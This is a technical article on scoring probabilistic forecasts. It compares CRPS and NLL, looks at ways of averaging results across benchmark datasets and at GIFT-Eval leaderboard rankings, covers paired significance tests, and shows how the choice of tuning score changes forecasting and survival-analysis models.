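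For a single forecast target, the natural and log scales mostly ranked the models alike, but the rankings differed noticeably once scores were averaged over dates and locations. The Hub's ensemble, which combines the teams' forecasts, stayed first on both scales. For cases, the ILM-EKF model did better on the log scale, which penalized its overshooting less. The Hub's baseline did worse on the log scale because it often gave substantial probability to zero, which makes a forecast extremely wide in relative terms. In general, the natural scale penalized models most for missing a peak, while the log scale gave more weight to missing an upswing when numbers were still low.

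The researchers had first removed observations marked as anomalies, about 13% of the total, and a few absurd forecasts that would have dominated the averages. Ordinary forecasts were therefore enough to change the ranking. The researchers recommend keeping the absurd forecasts in a real evaluation.

Zeros have no logarithm, so Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every number before taking logs. The choice of constant also changes the weights: with 0.001 instead of 1, the smallest countries had the most influence on the average, and with a very large constant the weights were almost the same as on the natural scale. Taking the logarithm of the CRPS itself, rather than of the forecasts and outcomes, gives an improper score. In their simulation, outcomes followed a log-normal distribution with a spread parameter of 1, but the forecast with the best expected log CRPS had a spread parameter of 0.9.

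The difference in NLL between two models is the same on the natural and log scales, so the choice of scale doesn't affect the comparison. For CRPS, Bosse and colleagues advise reporting log-scale scores alongside natural-scale ones. Errors during a large wave affect more people, so a health ministry may want them to count more, as they do on the natural scale.

### Combining datasets

A benchmark averages over the cases in each dataset and then over the datasets. To remove the units, many benchmarks divide each model's score by that of a simple baseline, often the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. The ratios can then be averaged in two ways. Suppose Model A has an MAE of 2 on one dataset and 30 on another, and Model B has 4 and 20. One possible baseline has MAEs of 4 and 40, and another has 10 and 30.

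| What is averaged | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| MAE, arithmetic mean | 16 | 12 |
| Ratio to the first baseline, arithmetic mean | 0.625 | 0.750 |
| Ratio to the second baseline, arithmetic mean | 0.600 | 0.533 |
| Ratio to the first baseline, geometric mean | 0.612 | 0.707 |
| Ratio to the second baseline, geometric mean | 0.447 | 0.516 |

With the arithmetic mean, which model wins depends on the baseline. With the geometric mean, Model A's result is 87% of Model B's under both baselines, because the baseline cancels out when one model's mean is divided by the other's. For this reason, *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, uses the geometric mean.

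Using the geometric mean can also make CRPS rank the same app first as NLL. If we treat the short and long routes as two datasets, the geometric mean of the CRPS values is 1.13 for App 1 and 1.26 for App 2. App 1 now ranks first on CRPS, although the forecasts and individual scores have not changed.

One very small ratio can greatly lower a geometric mean, so Shchur and colleagues limit every ratio to between 0.01 and 100. Even so, a ratio of 0.01 on one task in 100 lowers the mean by 4.5%. Taking a geometric mean also amounts to averaging logarithms, so the overconfidence in Bosse and colleagues' simulation could return if each dataset had only a few cases. It fades when each logarithm is of an average over thousands of cases.

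Dividing by the baseline's score has a similar flaw, because that score depends on the outcomes. Bosse and colleagues note that the resulting score is strictly speaking improper, but most people consider this harmless in practice. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response* uses such a ratio to compare each team's CRPS with that of the combined forecast. Dividing by something known before the forecast, such as past errors, avoids the problem.

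Mean ranks need no baseline, but they ignore the size of the gaps between models and depend on which other models are included. If Model A beats Model B on two of three datasets, their mean ranks are 1.33 and 1.67. Now suppose two more models are added that lose to both on the two datasets where Model A won, but land between them on the third. Model A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, with a mean of 2.00, while Model B's mean stays at 1.67, so Model B now ranks ahead of Model A.

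A model's win rate, the share of its comparisons with other models that it wins, has the same weakness. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) reports both win rates and geometric means for fev-bench. By geometric mean, the forecasting model TabPFN-TS-3 reduced the baseline's loss by 43.1% and TiRex by 42.6%, but TiRex won 69.8% of its comparisons and TabPFN-TS-3 only 61.7%.

Standardised scores subtract the models' average score on a dataset and divide by the standard deviation of their scores. They keep some information about the size of the gaps between models, but one failed model can erase it. If three models score 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the best two are 1 standard deviation apart. If a fourth model scores 10, they are only 0.02 apart, and the dataset hardly affects their order in the overall average.

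NLL can be zero or negative, and changing the units adds a constant to it, so it makes sense to subtract a baseline's NLL from a model's but not to divide by it. The average of these differences over datasets ranks the models the same way for any baseline and any units.

### How far MASE and CRPS agree on GIFT-Eval

*GIFT-Eval* introduced a widely used benchmark with over 144,000 time series from seven domains. It reports two scores on 97 forecasting tasks. The first, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), divides the MAE of the median forecast for each series by the seasonal naive forecast's error on that series' past. The second approximates CRPS by the doubled pinball loss at the nine deciles and divides it by the sum of the absolute outcomes in the dataset. The benchmark then divides both scores by the seasonal naive forecast's score on each task and takes the geometric mean over all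 tasks.

Meyer and colleagues list both scores for 18 pre-trained models as of September 2026. These are the top three and the models that moved by at least two places:

| Model | CRPS | Place | MASE | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3.0 | 0.4557 | 1 | 0.6668 | 1 |
| Granite-PatchTST-FM | 0.4672 | 2 | 0.6846 | 2 |
| t0-beta | 0.4738 | 3 | 0.6865 | 3 |
| Toto-2.0-1B | 0.4784 | 6 | 0.6992 | 8 |
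| Tafsut | 0.4809 | 7 | 0.6926 | 4 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.4854 | 9 | 0.6978 | 7 |
| TempoPFN | 0.5327 | 16 | 0.7875 | 18 |
| Sundial | 0.5590 | 18 | 0.7502 | 16 |

The rank correlation between the two rankings is 0.97, and 143 of the 153 pairs of models have the same order on both scores. Most of the changes are in the middle, where the models in places 4 to 9 differ by only 2% in CRPS. On TIME, a newer benchmark that scores models the same way on different data, only three of 78 pairs change order.

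This close agreement partly reflects how similar the models are. Most of them now output quantiles, and the median that MASE scores is one of the nine quantiles used to compute CRPS. The rankings differ more when the models' outputs are less alike. For the ten older or adapted models that *KALEIDO* (2026) compares on GIFT-Eval, the rank correlation between MASE and CRPS is only 0.71. Its own system, which adapts an image model to forecasting, ranks fourth on MASE and seventh on CRPS, while Moirai-B ranks last on MASE and fifth on CRPS. The image model alone outputs point forecasts, so its CRPS equals its absolute error. The full system beats it by 7.4% on MASE and by 19.3% on CRPS, and the CRPS gap is larger because the full system outputs a distribution.

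The two orders also differ more near the top of the full leaderboard, which includes systems that combine several models. In *TW3Cast*, Thierry and Rochet (2026) ranked 130 entries on each task on 14 September 2026 and averaged the ranks. Their own system came third on MASE and eighth on the quantile loss.

A model can even make usable point forecasts while its predicted distributions are very poor. On the *BOOM leaderboard*, which covers another forecasting benchmark, the statistical method AutoETS has a MASE of 0.842, better than the naive forecast's 1, but its CRPS is 1.975, almost twice the naive forecast's. Its mean rank is still better than the naive forecast's, which is consistent with a small number of extremely bad forecasts raising its average CRPS.

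Even a small disagreement between MASE and CRPS on GIFT-Eval is hard to interpret, because the two scores also scale the data differently. Suppose one dataset covers two products, with an MAE of 100 on the first and 5 on the second. GIFT-Eval's CRPS pools the products, so removing 5% of the error on the first improves the score as much as removing all the error on the second. MASE divides each product's error by that product's past error. If those past errors were also 100 and 5, removing all the error on the second product would improve the score 20 times as much as removing 5% of the error on the first.

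Shchur and colleagues avoid this confusion by dividing each series' quantile loss by the same number that scales its MASE. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) ranked models on MASE and then on MAE and RMSE relative to the seasonal naive forecast. The rankings agreed closely, so MASE's scaling had little effect there. When all outcomes share one unit, no scaling is needed. The company Macrocosm ran a test on hourly electricity prices in Texas for Meyer and colleagues' paper, and MAE and CRPS put all six pre-trained models in the same order.

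## Checking that a gap between models is more than noise

A leaderboard reports averages over one set of cases, and another set would have given different averages. Two measures may therefore rank two models differently only because one average happened to favour the wrong model. More data would remove that disagreement, but not one that arises because the measures reward different things.

### Why NLL averages are unstable

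Suppose again that one ride in 300 is a breakdown that takes 30 minutes, and the other ride times follow Normal(10, 2). Even with unlimited rides, CRPS ranks a forecast of Normal(10, 2) above Normal(10, 2.4) and NLL ranks them the other way round, so the disagreement is not due to noise.

In a test of only 300 rides, the ordinary rides give the narrower forecast a total NLL lead of about 8.9. A single breakdown adds 15.1 more to its NLL than to the wider forecast's, which wipes out that lead. But 37% of such tests contain no breakdown, and then the narrower forecast nearly always wins. Overall, it ranks first on NLL in about 38% of tests, so NLL often seems to agree with CRPS by luck. On CRPS, one breakdown shifts the total by only 0.23 minutes, compared with a lead of 3.1 minutes from ordinary rides, and the narrower forecast ranks first in roughly 97% of tests.

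Even without breakdowns, NLL is less stable, because the NLL of a normal forecast includes the squared error. If outcomes are normal, the 4.6% that lie more than two standard deviations from the centre contribute 26% of the sum of squared errors but only 14% of the sum of absolute errors. For distant outcomes, CRPS grows like the absolute error, so its average depends less on them. Overconfidence makes NLL noisier. The NLL of a single case has a standard deviation of 0.71 if the forecast's spread is right and 2.83 if the spread is half what it should be.

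### Redrawing the training data 50 times

The training data are a sample too, and a model trained on different examples would get a different score. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, measured how much this matters when examples are scarce. They compared six ways of getting a predictive distribution from a small neural network:

- **MAP** trains one network that outputs a mean and a variance.
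- **Monte Carlo dropout** switches off random parts of the network and combines 50 predictions.
- **Deep ensembles** combine several networks that start from different random values.
- **SWAG** fits a normal distribution to the network weights that occur late in training.
- **Bayes by Backprop** learns a distribution for every weight.
- **Conformal prediction** sets the width of its intervals from errors on held-out data. The researchers fitted a normal distribution to these intervals to compute CRPS and NLL.

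They used one synthetic dataset and four real ones, with training sets of 30 to 500 examples where the data allowed. For each size they drew 50 training sets, trained every method from scratch on each and scored it on the same test set. These are the mean CRPS values on the synthetic data, with the standard deviation over the 50 draws in brackets:

| Training examples | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensembles |
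|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.240 (0.042) | 0.223 (0.029) |
| 50 | 0.192 (0.015) | 0.206 (0.017) |
| 100 | 0.178 (0.011) | 0.194 (0.014) |
| 200 | 0.161 (0.006) | 0.186 (0.009) |
| 500 | 0.149 (0.004) | 0.170 (0.005) |

Ensembles lead with 30 examples and dropout leads from 50 onwards. To judge how certain each lead is, the researchers fitted a statistical model in which a score is the method's long-run mean, plus an effect of the training draw that all methods share, plus noise whose size depends on the method. The model gives the probability that dropout has the lower long-run CRPS:

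| Training examples | Synthetic | Energy | Concrete | Kin8nm (robot arm) | Yacht |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 1.00 | – |
| 500 | 1.00 | – | 0.95 | 1.00 | – |

The reversal on the synthetic data is therefore more than noise, and the better method depends on the number of examples. A single draw could easily have hidden this. With 30 examples, the gap is 0.017 and the two standard deviations combine to 0.051. If the two scores varied independently, one run of each method would rank the wrong one first 37% of the time.

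On the Energy data, which concern the energy efficiency of buildings, dropout leads with few examples and ensembles overtake it at 200. On the Concrete data, which concern concrete strength, the probability is 0.450 at 200 examples and 0.945 at 500, just short of the 0.95 that the researchers require. They conclude that no single number of examples is enough for every dataset.

NLL can give a different order from CRPS. These are the results on the synthetic data with 50 examples, along with the share of outcomes that fell inside each method's 90% interval:

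| Method | CRPS | NLL | Inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.192 (0.015) | 0.96 (0.33) | 69% |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.202 (0.016) | 2.15 (0.53) | 57% |
| Deep ensembles | 0.206 (0.017) | 2.38 (0.67) | 58% |
| Conformal prediction | 0.240 (0.021) | 0.62 (0.11) | 93% |
| MAP | 0.277 (0.023) | 28.88 (4.94) | 0% |
| SWAG | 1.287 (2.553) | 1.84 (1.27) | 89% |

Conformal prediction ranks fourth on CRPS and first on NLL. Its lead on NLL is large compared with the noise, and its intervals are the only ones that contain at least 90% of outcomes, so the rankings seem to differ because the two measures treat overconfidence differently. MAP's NLL would exceed a million without the imposed minimum standard deviation of 0.05.

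They report that CRPS varies much less than NLL between draws. In their tables, this holds for every method except SWAG, which often failed to train on small samples. Coverage, the share of outcomes inside the interval, was unreliable with fewer than 100 examples.

They also checked whether CRPS and the interval score rank the six methods alike, but did not compare CRPS with NLL. The interval score adds the width of a prediction interval to a penalty for outcomes outside it. The median rank correlation (Kendall's tau) over the 50 draws was about 0.58 with 30 examples and 0.75 with 500. With six methods, 0.75 means the two measures order about two of the 15 pairs differently.

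### The minimum detectable difference

A lead that is certain on average may still fail to appear in the next experiment. For this, Zhan and colleagues define the minimum detectable difference, the smallest true gap that would give a new experiment a chance $\gamma$ of putting the better method first:

$$\mathrm{MDD} = z_\gamma\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\mu_A - \mu_B) + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}.$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the long-run mean scores of the two methods, and the variance term is the remaining uncertainty about their difference. The standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ measure how much each method's score varies between draws. The effect both methods share cancels when the scores are subtracted. For $\gamma = 0.8$, the normal quantile $z_\gamma$ is 0.84.

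For dropout and ensembles with 50 synthetic examples, the square root is about 0.025, so the minimum detectable difference is 0.021. The observed gap is only 0.015. Although the probability that dropout is better on average is 1.000, a new experiment would therefore put it first only 72% of the time. The researchers find that raising that 72% to 80% takes at least 200 examples. Averaging over ten training draws would also cut the minimum detectable difference to roughly 0.007.

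"Detectable" here requires only that the new experiment put the right method first. A conventional power calculation also requires statistical significance. At the 5% level, that would replace 0.84 with 0.84 + 1.96 = 2.80 and raise the threshold to 0.07.

### When one run misleads

Many benchmarks train each model once. *A Tale of Two Variances* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies how far a single result can fall from the average of 50 runs, using six datasets with 10 to 2,000 training examples. This error was often largest at intermediate sizes. On Seoul bike-rental data, MAP's typical error with 100 examples was 94% of its average CRPS, and only 5.9% of single runs came within 10% of that average. On the robot-arm data, MAP's typical error peaked at 40% with 500 examples, while dropout's never exceeded 10%.

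More training data can therefore make a single result less reliable. The peaks affected MAP and deep ensembles, whose networks learn the variance directly by minimising NLL. Training MAP with a modified NLL removed most of the irregularity. The paper recommends repeating runs where the variance between them is largest, and finds that this variance predicts the error of a single run well. For CRPS that is almost true by definition, because the error is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The relationship is weaker for NLL, perhaps partly because the average NLL can be close to zero, which makes a relative error meaningless.

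### Testing the difference case by case

If two trained models have predicted the same cases, a paired test shows whether the gap in their average scores could be due to the choice of cases. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (Diebold and Mariano, 1995) proposed the standard version, which works with almost any measure.

Suppose rides follow Normal(10, 2), and two apps forecast the same 100 rides. App F forecasts Normal(10, 2) and App G forecasts Normal(11, 2). The evaluator chooses one measure, here NLL, and computes the difference $d_i = S(F_i, y_i) - S(G_i, y_i)$ for every ride. The test statistic divides the average difference $\bar d$ by its standard error:

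$$t = \frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma / \sqrt{n}}.$$

The differences have an expected average of −0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error is 0.5 divided by 10, or 0.05, so $t$ is about −2.5. If the apps had equal expected scores, $t$ would fall outside ±1.96 in about 5% of tests. The evaluator therefore rejects the hypothesis of equal expected scores, and the negative sign favours App F.

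Pairing makes the test more sensitive, because an unusual ride raises both apps' scores and much of that effect cancels in the difference. If each app had forecast a different set of 100 rides, the same gap would give a $t$ of only about −1.1.

The test assumes that the average difference and its variance are stable over time, that dependence between cases fades as they get further apart, and that there are enough cases for $t$ to be roughly normal. Forecasts that look several steps ahead have overlapping errors. For $k$ steps ahead, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, describe a common correction,

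$$\hat\sigma^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\hat\gamma_j,$$

where $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences and $\hat\gamma_j$ is their covariance with the differences $j$ steps earlier. If the apps forecast two days ahead and the differences on neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.5, the variance doubles. The value of $t$ shrinks to −1.8, which is no longer significant.

The paired test treats the trained models as fixed, so it cannot show that a training method would win again with new training data. Zhan and colleagues' redraws address that question, but they keep the test set fixed, so their probabilities leave out the noise from the test cases.

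A test result applies only to the measure used to compute the differences. In the earlier example, the true distribution is Normal(0, 1), Model A forecasts Normal(0, 2) and Model B forecasts Normal(0, 0.5). With 400 outcomes, the CRPS test has a typical $t$ of 3.3 in favour of B, and the NLL test has a typical $t$ of 3.7 in favour of A. Both gaps are real and significant. The MAE test can't be computed, because the two models have the same absolute error in every case.

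Two measures can also rank models in the same order while the gap is significant on only one of them. Lerch and colleagues compared forecasts of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. A model with time-varying parameters and volatility beat a simpler one on both CRPS and NLL, for both quantities and both forecast horizons. The p-values were between 0.00 and 0.06, except for NLL on growth four quarters ahead, where it was 0.37. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the models are equally good, so 0.37 does not establish that one model is better or that they are equal.

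The weakest quarters help explain the exception. In the roughly 10% of quarters with the lowest growth, the flexible model's average NLL was 3.32, against 2.01 for the simpler model. Those few quarters reduced its overall lead by about 0.13, and the lead that remained was only 0.10. (Scores for these quarters alone would be a misleading way to rank the models, but they show where the noise comes from.)

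### Is the steadier score the better one?

Zhan and colleagues use CRPS as their main measure partly because it varies less between draws than NLL. But the two standard deviations aren't directly comparable because they have different units. Measuring the outcomes in seconds instead of minutes would multiply the CRPS standard deviation by 60 and leave the NLL standard deviation unchanged. Low variance alone also doesn't make a score useful, since a score that gave every model the same number would have no variance.

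How well a measure tells two models apart depends on the size of the gap relative to the noise. In the table for 50 examples, the CRPS gap between dropout and ensembles is 0.6 times the combined standard deviation of the two scores, and the NLL gap is 1.9 times. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, one run of each method would rank dropout first 73% of the time on CRPS and 97% on NLL. NLL separates these two methods better, even though it is noisier, because ensembles are more overconfident and NLL penalises that heavily.

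In a simulation in *Verification* (Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, 2017), sampling noise changed how forecasters ranked. Outcomes were normally distributed, and four forecasters each fitted a different type of distribution to past data. With 1,000 cases, MAE and CRPS ranked the log-normal forecaster above the normal one, while NLL ranked the normal one first. With a million cases, all three measures ranked the normal forecaster first, as NLL had with 1,000, so the earlier disagreement came from sampling. When outcomes followed a skewed Gumbel distribution, NLL also gave the correct order with 1,000 cases, while MAE and CRPS ranked the true distribution only third. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen recommend using several scores and reporting confidence intervals, which they compute by resampling the cases many times and recalculating the average (bootstrapping).

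The Neyman-Pearson lemma helps explain NLL's success when one of the forecasts is the true distribution. It shows that the most powerful test between two fully specified distributions compares the products of the densities they gave to the outcomes. Taking logarithms turns this into a comparison of total NLL. Lerch and colleagues point out that a paired test on NLL has almost the same form and so comes close to the best possible power.

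The lemma doesn't apply when both forecasts are wrong, and CRPS can then do better than NLL. In one of Lerch and colleagues' simulations, the true distribution had a heavy right tail. One forecast was an equal mixture of the true distribution and a normal distribution, and the other was that normal distribution alone. With 100 outcomes, the CRPS test identified the mixture as better more often than the NLL test did.

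CRPS can also rank models consistently because it gives little weight to what the user cares about. In the breakdown example, it ranks the narrower forecast first in roughly 97% of tests because a breakdown hardly affects the comparison. That ranking is right for a rider whose losses grow with each minute of error. A bus company that must plan for breakdowns can't rely on it, however consistent it is, and needs a test with enough breakdowns in it.

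Weighting CRPS towards extremes does not make up for a lack of extremes in the sample. Lerch and colleagues show that if the weight covers only values above every outcome in the sample, the forecast that gives those values less probability gets the better score, even when the true distribution has the heavier tail.

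## Training and tuning against one measure

The earlier comparisons treated each model as finished. By then, its builders have usually trained it on one measure and often tuned it on another. If one model was tuned for CRPS and another for NLL, their CRPS scores will partly reflect that difference in tuning.

### Loss, settings and stopping point

A measure can shape a model as its training loss, through the choice of hyperparameters, and by deciding when training ends.

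The training loss is the score that the fitting procedure lowers step by step. At each step the procedure computes how the loss changes with every parameter and moves the parameters downhill, so the slope of the loss determines what the model learns. For a normal forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and with $z = (y-\mu)/\sigma$, an outcome $y$ pulls on the centre with a strength of

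$$\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma^2}\ \text{ under NLL} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\Phi(z) - 1\ \text{ under CRPS},$$

and it pulls the spread upwards with a strength of

$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^3} - \frac{1}{\sigma}\ \text{ under NLL} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt\pi} - 2\varphi(z)\ \text{ under CRPS}.$$

Suppose the current forecast for a bus ride, in minutes, is Normal(10, 2), and the training data contain one ride that took 13 minutes and another that took 30 because the bus broke down.

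| Loss | Pull on centre, 13 min | Pull on centre, 30 min | Pull on spread, 13 min | Pull on spread, 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 6 | 40 | none | none |
| NLL | 0.75 | 5.00 | 0.63 | 49.5 |
| CRPS | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.56 |

The numbers can be compared only within a row. The breakdown pulls on the spread 79 times as hard as the 13-minute ride under NLL, and 1.8 times as hard under CRPS. A model trained on NLL therefore widens its forecasts after a few extreme cases, while one trained on CRPS hardly changes them. NLL also divides the pull on the centre by the squared spread, so cases with wide forecasts have little effect on the centre.

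These differences would vanish with unlimited data and a model family that contains the true distribution, because that distribution minimizes every strictly proper loss. In practice, data are finite and model families are restricted, so different losses produce different fitted distributions. Landsgesell and colleagues therefore treat the score as part of the learning procedure.

To choose hyperparameters, such as the size of a network, the builder trains one candidate for each setting, scores them all on validation data not used in training, and keeps the best. The tuning score only selects among candidates that the loss has already produced, so it doesn't need a usable slope. It can be almost any measure, including one that ignores half of what the model predicts.

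Choosing when to stop training is a choice of the same kind. Training runs in epochs, which are passes through the training data, and the builder can save a copy of the model (a checkpoint) after each one. One method is to finish the run and keep the checkpoint with the best validation score. Another is early stopping, which ends the run once the validation score has failed to improve for a fixed number of epochs, called the patience, so the score also limits which checkpoints are produced.

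### Tuning a single spread

Suppose outcomes follow Normal(0, 1) nine times in ten and Normal(0, 5) otherwise. The model is a normal distribution centred on 0, and only its spread $\sigma$ can be tuned. No value of $\sigma$ makes the model correct, because a single normal distribution can't match a mixture of two with different spreads.

The average squared outcome is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 25 = 3.4$, so the expected NLL is

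$$\log\sigma + \tfrac12\log 2\pi + \frac{3.4}{2\sigma^2}.$$

This is lowest when $\sigma^2 = 3.4$, which gives a spread of 1.84. The expected CRPS is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\Big(0.9\sqrt{\sigma^2+1} + 0.1\sqrt{\sigma^2+25}\Big) - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi},$$

which is lowest at about 1.17. The MAE is 1.117 whatever the spread, because the median stays at 0. Someone who tuned this model on MAE would be left with an arbitrary spread, perhaps the first one on the list.

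| Spread | Lowest score | NLL | CRPS | MAE | Outcomes inside the 95% interval | Outcomes inside the 50% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.84 | NLL | 2.03 | 0.891 | 1.117 | 95% | 73% |
| 1.17 | CRPS | 2.32 | 0.855 | 1.117 | 92% | 53% |

The high-variance tenth of the cases contributes 2.5 of the average squared outcome of 3.4, so it largely determines the spread with the lowest NLL. Including those cases raises the best spread from 1 to 1.84 under NLL, but only from 1 to 1.17 under CRPS.

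The 95% interval seems to favour NLL, and the 50% interval counts against it. The wider forecast has an accurate 95% interval but a 50% interval that is far too wide, and the narrower forecast has roughly the opposite faults. Which fault matters more depends on whether the user plans for ordinary days or for bad ones.

Noise in the validation data adds to the difference. With 100 validation cases, the spread chosen on NLL has a standard deviation of about 0.36 across validation sets, and the spread chosen on CRPS about 0.11. With 20 cases, one validation set in eight contains no wild case, and tuning on either score then gives a spread near 1.

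### Fine-tuning TabPFN on different scores

In the spread example, tuning on a score gave the best result on that score. This is guaranteed when the data are unlimited and the search covers every setting. Landsgesell and colleagues tested whether it happens in practice with TabPFN, a pre-trained neural network that reads the known rows of a table and predicts the missing values as a distribution. They fine-tuned (trained further) separate copies of one version of the model, each on a different score, and evaluated every copy on many scores using the datasets in their benchmark, ScoringBench.

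Several of the scores belong to one family, the energy scores, which generalise CRPS with an exponent $\beta$:

$$\mathbb{E}|X-y|^\beta - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|^\beta.$$

At $\beta = 1$ this is CRPS. At $\beta = 2$ the first term is the forecast's variance plus the squared distance from its mean to the outcome. The second term cancels the variance, leaving the squared error of the mean, which is proper but not strictly proper. For a point forecast the score is the miss raised to the power $\beta$, so the penalty for a miss of 100 is 100 times the penalty for a miss of 1 under CRPS, 10,000 times at $\beta = 2$ and 10 times at $\beta = 0.5$.

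The variant fine-tuned at $\beta = 0.5$ ranked among the best at every exponent tested, while variants fine-tuned at larger exponents did not consistently lead even at their own, so matching the training score to the final score is not always best. Fine-tuning on squared error cut RMSE by about 1% on average, but under scores that depend on the predicted density its gains were smaller or turned into losses. Similarly, in ScoringBench's later CRPS ranking, Landsgesell and colleagues found a variant fine-tuned on a logarithmic relative of CRPS in third place, ahead of the original model.

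They suggest that the training score may interact with the length of training, the capacity of the model and the other hyperparameters. For example, a score with large, erratic slopes might need a smaller step size, so a fixed step size would put it at a disadvantage. The experiments don't separate these factors, so they can't show whether an exponent of 0.5 is better in itself or only suited the settings used. The comparison across exponents also covers only fine-tuning of one pre-trained model, and it reports ranks, which hide the size of the gaps.

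The training score still matters. Landsgesell and colleagues suggest treating it as another hyperparameter, by training with several scores and keeping the one that gives the best validation results on the score used for the final comparison.

### Survival models tuned three times

The choice of tuning score has had larger effects in survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as a death or machine failure. The outcome is often censored, meaning the study ended or the patient left before the event, so researchers know only that the time was longer than some value.

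The usual measure in survival analysis is the concordance index, roughly the share of patient pairs for which the model correctly predicts who has the event first. It depends only on the order of the predictions, so a model that gives every patient a risk ten times too high can have a perfect concordance index, much as a forecast with a badly wrong spread can have a perfect MAE.

The integrated Brier score measures the probabilities too. For each time $t$, it takes the squared gap between the predicted probability that the event has happened by then and the actual outcome, then averages these gaps over a period of time. CRPS adds up the same squared gaps over all thresholds, so without censoring, the integrated Brier score differs only in covering a limited period and dividing by its length. For the 13-minute bus ride and the forecast Normal(10, 2), the CRPS is 1.99 minutes, and the integrated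 Brier score over the first 20 minutes is 1.99/20, or 0.10. With censoring, the integrated Brier score gives extra weight to some of the observed cases to make up for the missing ones.

Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026), in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, compared ten methods on 49 datasets. They tuned each method three times, once for each of the concordance index, the integrated Brier score and a mean absolute error that replaces censored times with estimates. They split every dataset five times, each time holding out a fifth of the cases for testing and dividing the rest into training and validation parts. Then they scored all the tuned models on all the measures.

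The table shows how the test results changed when models were tuned on the integrated Brier score instead of concordance. The numbers are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between datasets. For scale, predicting a 50% probability for everyone at all times gives an integrated Brier score of 0.25 without censoring.

| Method | Change in integrated Brier score (lower is better) | Change in concordance (higher is better) |
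|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | −0.083 | +0.001 |
| SurvTRACE (neural network) | −0.068 | +0.002 |
| DeepHit (neural network) | −0.032 | −0.001 |
| DeepSurv (neural network) | −0.020 | +0.009 |
| CoxTime (neural network) | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| CoxNet (linear) | −0.002 | −0.009 |
| Random survival forest | −0.001 | 0.000 |

The flexible methods' probabilities became much more accurate, with almost no loss in concordance. The linear method and the forest barely changed. Comparing integrated Brier scores after tuning on concordance, the common practice, would therefore have understated the performance of XGBoost and the neural networks relative to the simpler methods.

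XGBoost's spread setting helps explain its large gain. In one of the two versions of XGBoost, the trees predict the logarithm of the survival time, and a fixed spread of 0.5, 1 or 2 turns this prediction into a distribution. If the tree predictions stay the same, changing the spread does not change the order of the patients, so concordance can distinguish the three values only through their effect on how the trees grow. This is similar to the spread example, with concordance instead of MAE.

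Tuning on the integrated Brier score did not produce good predictions of the event time. The next table gives the percentage of datasets on which each method had a lower absolute error than the Kaplan-Meier estimate, a baseline that predicts the same survival curve for everyone.

| Method | Tuned on concordance | Tuned on integrated Brier score | Tuned on absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All methods | 49.9 | 50.1 | 72.3 |
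| Random survival forest | 83.0 | 85.1 | 89.4 |
| SurvTRACE | 42.1 | 43.6 | 87.2 |
| XGBoost | 49.0 | 46.9 | 77.6 |
| DeepSurv | 20.4 | 16.3 | 55.1 |

When tuned on concordance, SurvTRACE beat the baseline about half as often as the forest did, but when tuned on absolute error, it did so almost as often as the forest. Some of these improvements came from correcting nonsensical predictions. For example, DeepSurv's median error was about 67 times the baseline's after tuning on concordance and 3% below the baseline's after tuning on absolute error. For some methods, however, tuning on absolute error instead of the integrated Brier score worsened the latter, by 0.024 for DeepHit, 0.019 for SurvTRACE and 0.015 for XGBoost.

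About one run in ten failed, mostly because it ran out of time or memory, but repeating the analysis on the datasets where every method finished showed the same trends. The grids of settings range from eight combinations for SurvTRACE to 84 for XGBoost, so the results describe each method together with its grid. For XGBoost and the neural networks, the tuning score also decided when training stopped, so part of their gain may come from a better stopping point. The study doesn't separate this effect from that of choosing better settings.

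### One network, last or first

A smaller experiment shows how much the choice of tuning score can affect a single model's results. In *A Reproducible and Extensible Framework for Benchmarking Competing Risks Survival Models*, Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2026) studied competing risks, where one event rules out another, as death from heart disease rules out death from cancer. They tuned all six methods in their main comparison on the integrated Brier score. They then retuned DeepHit on concordance and on its own training loss, using the records of 1,936 breast cancer patients.

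| DeepHit tuned on | Integrated Brier score | Concordance, Antolini's version | Concordance, Uno's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Brier score | 0.1557 | 0.626 | 0.624 |
| Concordance, Antolini's version | 0.1651 | 0.683 | 0.600 |
| Its own training loss | 0.1650 | 0.684 | 0.601 |

DeepHit's training loss adds a penalty for wrongly ordered pairs to a likelihood term, which probably explains why tuning on the loss and tuning on Antolini's concordance gave almost the same result. Uno's concordance also measures ordering, but it corrects for censoring and reduces each patient's predicted curve to one number. It moved in the opposite direction, so "tuned on concordance" is incomplete without the version.

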